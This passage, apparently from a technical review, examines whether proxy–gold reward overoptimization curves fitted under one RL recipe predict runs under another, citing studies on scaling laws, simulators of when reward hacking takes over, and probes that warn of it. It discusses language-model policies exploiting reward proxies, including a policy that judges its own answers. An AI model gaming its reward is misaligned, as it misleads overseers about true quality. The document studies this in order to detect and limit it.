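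A combined score can hide such differences. If each domain follows the reinforcement learning formula and the KL distances in all domains grow in fixed proportion, the weighted average has the same form, with coefficients that combine those of the domains. For example, if half the prompts follow the illustrative recipe A, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the other half have α = 1 and β = 0.25, and both halves always have the same KL distance, then the average has β = 0.325.

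| | Recipe A prompts | Other prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| KL distance at the peak (nats) | 20 | 403 | 64 |

A developer who stopped training when the average peaked would have lost 25 percent of the peak gain on the recipe A prompts, while results on the other prompts were still improving. The formula would fit the combined curve perfectly, so the developer could not detect this from the fit.

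The mix of domains is also unlikely to stay fixed in practice. The K2-Horizon recipe discards a prompt's group of answers if they all receive the same reward, and draws more prompts to fill the batch. As the policy masters one domain, the mix shifts toward the others. The combined α and β would then depend on the sampling rule as well as on the rewards.

### Judges and starting policies that change

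DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced learned reward models with the policy itself, which judges answers by rubric, and they describe the resulting scores as highly robust. But reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge as well as to answer, so the proxy can change with every update. α and β describe a fixed proxy, so a curve fitted over the whole run would combine the policy's movement with changes in its judging. If the policy came to prefer a certain kind of bad answer both as writer and as judge, proxy reward would rise without revealing the problem.

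V4.1-Flash's starting policy also changed between rounds of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek merged checkpoints from runs with different configurations and started the next round from the result. The plots of benchmark scores against cumulative steps break at each restart. KL distances can't simply be added across rounds the way step counts can. Two rounds of 9 and 16 nats have d values (the square root of KL) of 3 and 4, which combine roughly like lengths. If both rounds move the policy in the same direction, it ends about (3 + 4)² = 49 nats from the original start. If the directions are unrelated, it ends about 3² + 4² = 25 nats away.

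Measuring from the latest restart avoids this problem, but each round then needs a new zero point for gold reward and its own α and β. A later round may start where the proxy is already unreliable, and its coefficients would then differ from the first round's even if the reward and every training setting stayed the same.

The released model may not be a checkpoint from any reinforcement learning run. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained a new model to imitate more than ten expert models on answers the new model wrote itself, and GLM-5's training also ends with distillation from earlier checkpoints. The K2-Horizon developers merged the weights of their five experts and then fine-tuned the result on demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, the merged model scored higher than the search expert on BrowseComp, a web search benchmark (68.1 vs. 62.5), but lower than the tool-use expert on τ³-Banking, a test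 of tool use in customer service (19.5 vs. 24.0).

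## Can a curve fitted under one recipe predict a run under another?

Nobody seems to have fitted α and β under one recipe and then tested them on a run under another. Some existing tests extrapolate a proxy–gold curve to larger KL distances under the same recipe, and others forecast task reward from the early part of a run. The closest anyone has come is a study that predicts when reward hacking will take over under a new recipe.

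### Extending a curve under the same recipe

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the gold rewards matched the formula well. This was a true advance prediction, but it extrapolated less far than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests. KL distance grew from 5.9 to 10.0 nats, and d, the variable in the formula, grew by only 30 percent.

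Their test for reinforcement learning is weaker. They fitted the coefficients to the part of each run below a cutoff and compared the curve with the rest of the run. But they had already seen the full runs when they chose the formula, and they had rejected log(1 + d) because it extrapolated worse, so the extrapolation isn't independent confirmation of the formula. When they extrapolated the proxy reward in the same way, the fits were consistently too low at large KL distances, so a developer who relied on them would underestimate the gap between proxy and gold.

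Gao and colleagues also advise caution about extrapolating to more capable models. Their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they think the trends may break down for policies that can.

### How small errors in the coefficients grow

The numbers below are illustrative. Both curves have α = 1, and β is 0.4 on the old curve and 0.5 on the new one.

| | Old curve, β = 0.4 | New curve, β = 0.5 |
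|---|---|---|
| KL distance at the peak (nats) | 20.1 | 7.4 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| Gold reward at 20.1 nats | 1.79 | 1.12 |

A developer who expected the old curve would stop the new run at 20.1 nats, with a gold reward of 1.12 instead of the peak of 1.36. In general, a run that stops at s times the best d keeps a fraction s(1 − log s) of the peak gain. Here s is 1.65, so the run keeps 82 percent. A run that makes the opposite mistake, stopping at 7.4 nats when the peak is at 20.1, keeps 91 percent. Underestimating β therefore loses a larger share of the peak gain than overestimating it by the same amount.

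Short runs make such errors likely. A curve with α = 1.04 and β = 0.5 stays within 0.06 of the old curve up to 4 nats of KL distance, but it peaks at 8.7 nats instead of 20.1. Gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across answers in these units, so a developer would need a very precise average gold reward at each KL distance to tell the curves apart before 4 nats.

### Forecasting task reward from compute

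Researchers have had more success in predicting how task reward grows with computation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with no KL penalty, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same dataset and fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

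C is the compute used so far, and R₀ is the initial pass rate. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the paper's largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's run closely predicted the next 50,000. A curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's run also stayed accurate up to 45,000. A power law fitted to the first half of the 8-billion-parameter run predicted an eventual pass rate of 100 percent, while the formula above predicted 64.5 percent, close to where the run was leveling off.

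The predictions used the first part of a run to predict the second, so each recipe needed its own fit. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling, and several settings changed the ceiling by more than that.

| Setting | Change | Ceiling | Compute at half the gain (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer | Off → on | 0.52 → 0.61 | Not listed |
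| Batch size | 768 → 2,048 | 0.610 → 0.645 | 2,542 → 10,909 |
| Longest answer (tokens) | 14,000 → 32,000 | 0.610 → 0.645 | 2,542 → 11,272 |
| Answers per prompt, same total batch | 16 → 32 | 0.610 → 0.595 | 2,542 → 2,936 |

The loss function also changed the ceiling. CISPO, which caps the probability ratio in each update much as the K2-Horizon recipe does, ended well above DAPO, a GRPO variant with a looser upper clipping limit. Changing only DAPO's upper clipping limit first raised the ceiling and then lowered it. The methods for averaging the loss over tokens and answers and for normalizing advantages mostly affected speed. Normalization could matter more with a learned reward model, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between nearly tied scores. These runs had no near ties, since the reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

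The effect of a setting also depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed those choices one at a time. Nearly all the ceilings stayed within the margin of error of ScaleRL's, including those for the DAPO loss and lower precision, which had made large differences in the earlier recipe. Someone who had measured the effect of precision there would have predicted a drop of 0.09 that didn't occur in ScaleRL.

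Early results could also be misleading. By the fitted values, the smaller-batch run had made 79 percent of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours and the larger-batch run only 21 percent, although the larger batch had the higher ceiling. The good predictions come from recipes that stayed stable, but some recipes never reached a plateau. One GRPO recipe, for example, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its answers ran into the length limit.

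Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted the formula above, which has a ceiling, and a straight line in log C to 200 steps of GRPO. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, a run trained on 48,000 mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while a run with 5,000 coding problems added began to level off, as the formula with a ceiling predicts. A modest change to the training data therefore changed which formula extrapolated better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but not for coding and planning.

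How useful an early measurement is depends on where it falls on the curve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that the slope against log C is small near the start and near the ceiling and largest in between. The slope is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the share of the eventual gain already made, so at 10 percent of the gain it is only 36 percent of its maximum. A developer who extrapolated from that slope would expect far too little improvement. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which trains a model to prove theorems, found that its fitted ceiling changed by only 1.1 percent when parts of the data were left out. The paper still treats the fit as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

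A recipe's best settings can change as runs grow. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing networks and fitted laws for both performance and the best settings. For each tenfold increase in computation, the best batch size grew by a factor of about 2.5 in one game and 1.8 in the other, while the best learning rate barely changed. At ten times the computation used for fitting, the predicted settings scored 32.0 in the first game and 63.5 in the second, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings found. The researchers could predict performance as an Elo rating, calculated from how often one agent outscored another, but not as average score. They argue against expecting such laws in every environment. The Elo result also suggests that whether a gold curve extrapolates could depend on the measure researchers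 record, reward model scores or win rates.

### A formula based on the optimizer's settings

A theory of how the settings shape the curve could, in principle, remove the need to fit each recipe separately. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, attempt this by assuming that a policy's average reward is enough to describe its state. The distance between the current reward and its final value then behaves like a weight on a spring, moving through a thick fluid. Momentum in the optimizer acts as inertia, and stale data reduce the damping:

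damping = [(1 − μ) − κηS]/η

Here η is the learning rate, μ is the momentum coefficient, S is the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that generates the answers, and κ is the spring's stiffness, which researchers must measure. With small η and fresh data, the motion is heavily damped and reward approaches its plateau exponentially. When κηS exceeds 1 − μ, the damping turns negative and training becomes unstable.

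The resulting curve fitted training reward on school mathematics problems with an R² of at least 0.91 across three models and two group sizes. It was fitted to completed runs, not used to forecast new ones, and many smooth curves that level off would fit about as well. Ghosh and colleagues tested the stability threshold only in a toy problem where their assumption holds exactly. Song and colleagues' experiments on asynchronous GRPO give the threshold some support, since the product of S and η also separated the stable runs from the ones that collapsed. But κ, the stiffness, is proportional to λ in the derivation, so it is unclear how the formula applies to the many large runs that set λ to zero.

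In the same model, group size changes the amount of noise but not the reward's average path, and the measured reward curves roughly agreed.

All these studies predict the reward that training optimizes, or the same kind of reward on held-out problems, but none predicts the gap between proxy and gold reward. A run could therefore follow its predicted reward curve while true quality fell. Khatri and colleagues saw a mild version of this when runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks although their held-out pass rate was still rising. Larger batches avoided the problem, so in this case the recipe changed how well the measured reward tracked wider ability, which could not be seen from the fitted curve.

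### Predicting when hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, come closest to testing transfer between recipes. They trained Qwen3 models on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded when reward hacking became dominant, meaning the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. Their dataset covers 325 runs under 33 recipes.

The same starting policy reached this point at very different times under different learning rates, prompt orders and numbers of answers per prompt, so the onset time under one recipe would not have predicted the onset time under another. A policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner.

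Deng and colleagues instead built a simulator of the training process. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, estimated from the untrained policy's answers. Each simulated step draws outcomes for the prompts in the batch, then adjusts the probabilities by a rule learned from real runs. Under this rule, a successful hack on one prompt can make hacks on other prompts more likely. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of onset times.

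They fitted the rule to 10 runs of a 600-million-parameter model and predicted 8 unseen recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Basis for the prediction | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| Simulator fitted to the smaller model | 11.3% | 0.85 |

Real runs of the same recipe did worse because onset varies so much by chance that five runs give a poor estimate of the median. The simulator also helped find prompt orders that allowed 96.6 percent more training before hacking took over.

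Sampling more answers per prompt made hacking start earlier, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. If 1 percent of answers are hacks, a group of 16 has a 15 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47 percent chance. Ghosh and colleagues found that group size had almost no effect on the reward curve, and Khatri and colleagues found little effect when they held the total batch fixed. The experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that a setting can change when hacking starts while having little effect on the reward curve.

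The simulator was tested only on new recipes that used the same pool of prompts and the same environment, and it needs a detector that recognizes the hacks. It predicts a time in training steps, not the height or KL distance of a gold peak. Still, its success shows that predictions can carry over between recipes when the recipe is one of the inputs.

### Reusing the coefficients unchanged

The simplest way to transfer a proxy–gold curve to a new recipe is to keep α and β and assume that both recipes produce the same behavior at the same KL distance. This assumption fails if the new recipe changes how much KL distance is wasted or which of the proxy's flaws the policy finds.

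It is reasonable to try using a curve fitted under one recipe to predict a run under another. The reinforcement learning formula, first fitted to PPO, has since described DPO and several related methods. With the recipe fixed, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, which let Gao and colleagues predict peak gold rewards for different reward model sizes. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL distance, and gold curves overlapped across values of λ. Gao and colleagues also saw visually similar results in the *WebGPT* setting. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, two different algorithms had nearly the same proxy curve. If the reward model explains so much of the variation, the curve might need only a small correction for a new recipe.

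The recipe can still matter even when β changes smoothly with reward model size. If a new recipe uses c² times as much KL distance to make the same changes, every β is divided by c. The trend would be just as smooth, but the coefficients fitted under the old recipe would be wrong for the new one.

The evidence against reusing a fitted curve is more direct, because it comes from experiments that measured gold reward with the proxy held fixed. Tang and colleagues lowered the gold curve just by shuffling the order of the training data. Ackermann and colleagues raised the curve for a small model by resetting the KL penalty's reference policy. In Gao and colleagues' own experiments, gold reward peaked at different heights under reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

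*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) seems to add some further evidence. Its method penalizes distance from a mixture of the current and starting policies, and on three datasets it earned more proxy reward at a given plotted distance than other online methods. However, the plots measure that method's distance from the mixture, which is smaller than its distance from the starting policy because the mixture includes the current policy. Part of the advantage may therefore come from how distance is measured.

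Gao and colleagues did reuse coefficients once, in a calculation about collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model during a run. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model and the same α and β, the gains add up to

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, splitting the distance to the original peak into four rounds would raise gold reward from 1.79 to 4.28. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that the formula behind this estimate must fail for a large number of rounds and that its assumptions need testing. A later round starts from a policy that training has already changed, so there is no strong reason to expect the same α and β.

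### Rescaling the curve from a pilot run

A developer could instead do a short pilot run under the new recipe, measure its gold reward, and stretch the old curve horizontally until it passes through that point. This assumes that the new recipe changes the KL distance needed to reach a given gold reward only by a constant factor, so the height of the peak stays the same. The developer then has to estimate only that factor, which makes the method much less sensitive to noise than refitting α and β.

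In the table's illustrative cases, the old curve always has α = 1 and β = 0.4 and peaks at 20.1 nats. The sampling noise is the same as in the earlier learning-rate example, where it adds 5 nats by the time gold reward peaks.

| How the new recipe differs | Pilot length (nats) | True peak (nats) | Predicted peak (nats) | Peak gain lost by stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times the KL distance for the same changes | 4 | 45 | 45 | None |
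| The same, with gold reward measured 0.05 too low | 4 | 45 | 53 | Under 1% |
| Sampling noise | 4 | 25 | 35 | 2% |
| Sampling noise | 1 | 25 | 58 | 14% |
| More exploitation of the proxy, β = 0.5 | 4 | 7.4 | 31 | 41% |

The method works well when its assumption holds, and tolerably when noise wastes a shrinking share of the KL distance, provided the pilot isn't too short. It fails badly in the last case, where the pilot's gold reward is low because the policy is exploiting the proxy. Under the method, that low reward counts as wasted KL distance, which leads to longer training. Reusing the old curve unchanged in that case would have lost only 18 percent.

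Comparing the pilot's gold reward with the old run's at the same proxy reward helps catch this error. If the pilot's gold reward is lower, the behavior has changed, and no horizontal stretch can correct that. The check covers only the part of the curve that the pilot reaches, so an exploit too rare to appear in the pilot can still take over later, as it does on the REINFORCE path in the three-answer example.

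A pilot run also has to match the start of the full run. If the pilot's learning rate falls to zero over 100 steps, its last steps move the policy much less than the same steps of a 1,000-step run would.

No study appears to have tested this method on proxy–gold curves. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that also learns from runs that need little compute, but it models how training changes behavior and doesn't assume that one curve is a stretched copy of another.

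Developers can also update their forecast during the full run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes checkpoints with a fixed set of answers that pass the proxy reward but fail the gold check. When the probe score reached about 0.55, sustained hacking followed within about 20 steps. At 0.35 it took about 40 steps, and at 0.15 more than 60. The score improved forecasts after accounting for how much the policy was already hacking. The warning gives developers time to stop the run, but it can't help them choose a recipe before training, and the step counts may depend on the learning rate.

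### Relying only on limits

The most cautious option is to carry over only what holds for every algorithm. The sampling method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, applied to gold scores, can estimate the highest gold reward any policy could reach at a given KL distance. This estimate remains valid if the algorithm or learning rate changes, but a different starting policy, set of prompts or gold evaluator would invalidate it.

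However, a limit poorly predicts the reward a run will reach. On summarization, the best GRPO run reached only 73 percent of the limit for proxy reward, and the best PPO run reached 55 percent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not compare trained policies with the limit for gold reward, which would probably be even looser because it describes a policy trained on a perfect reward.

The data-based limit of Aouad and colleagues also holds when the labels are noisy, but nobody has tested it on trained policies. Their recommended KL budget, about 12 nats for 100,000 comparisons, is hard to apply as a stopping rule because it assumes that the policy uses KL distance efficiently. A recipe as inefficient as the best PPO run on summarization might have to reach 40 nats to make equal use of the data.

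A developer can use these two limits to determine that a hoped-for gain is impossible, or that more KL distance can't extract anything further from the data. Finding where gold reward will start to fall still requires gold measurements from the new run.
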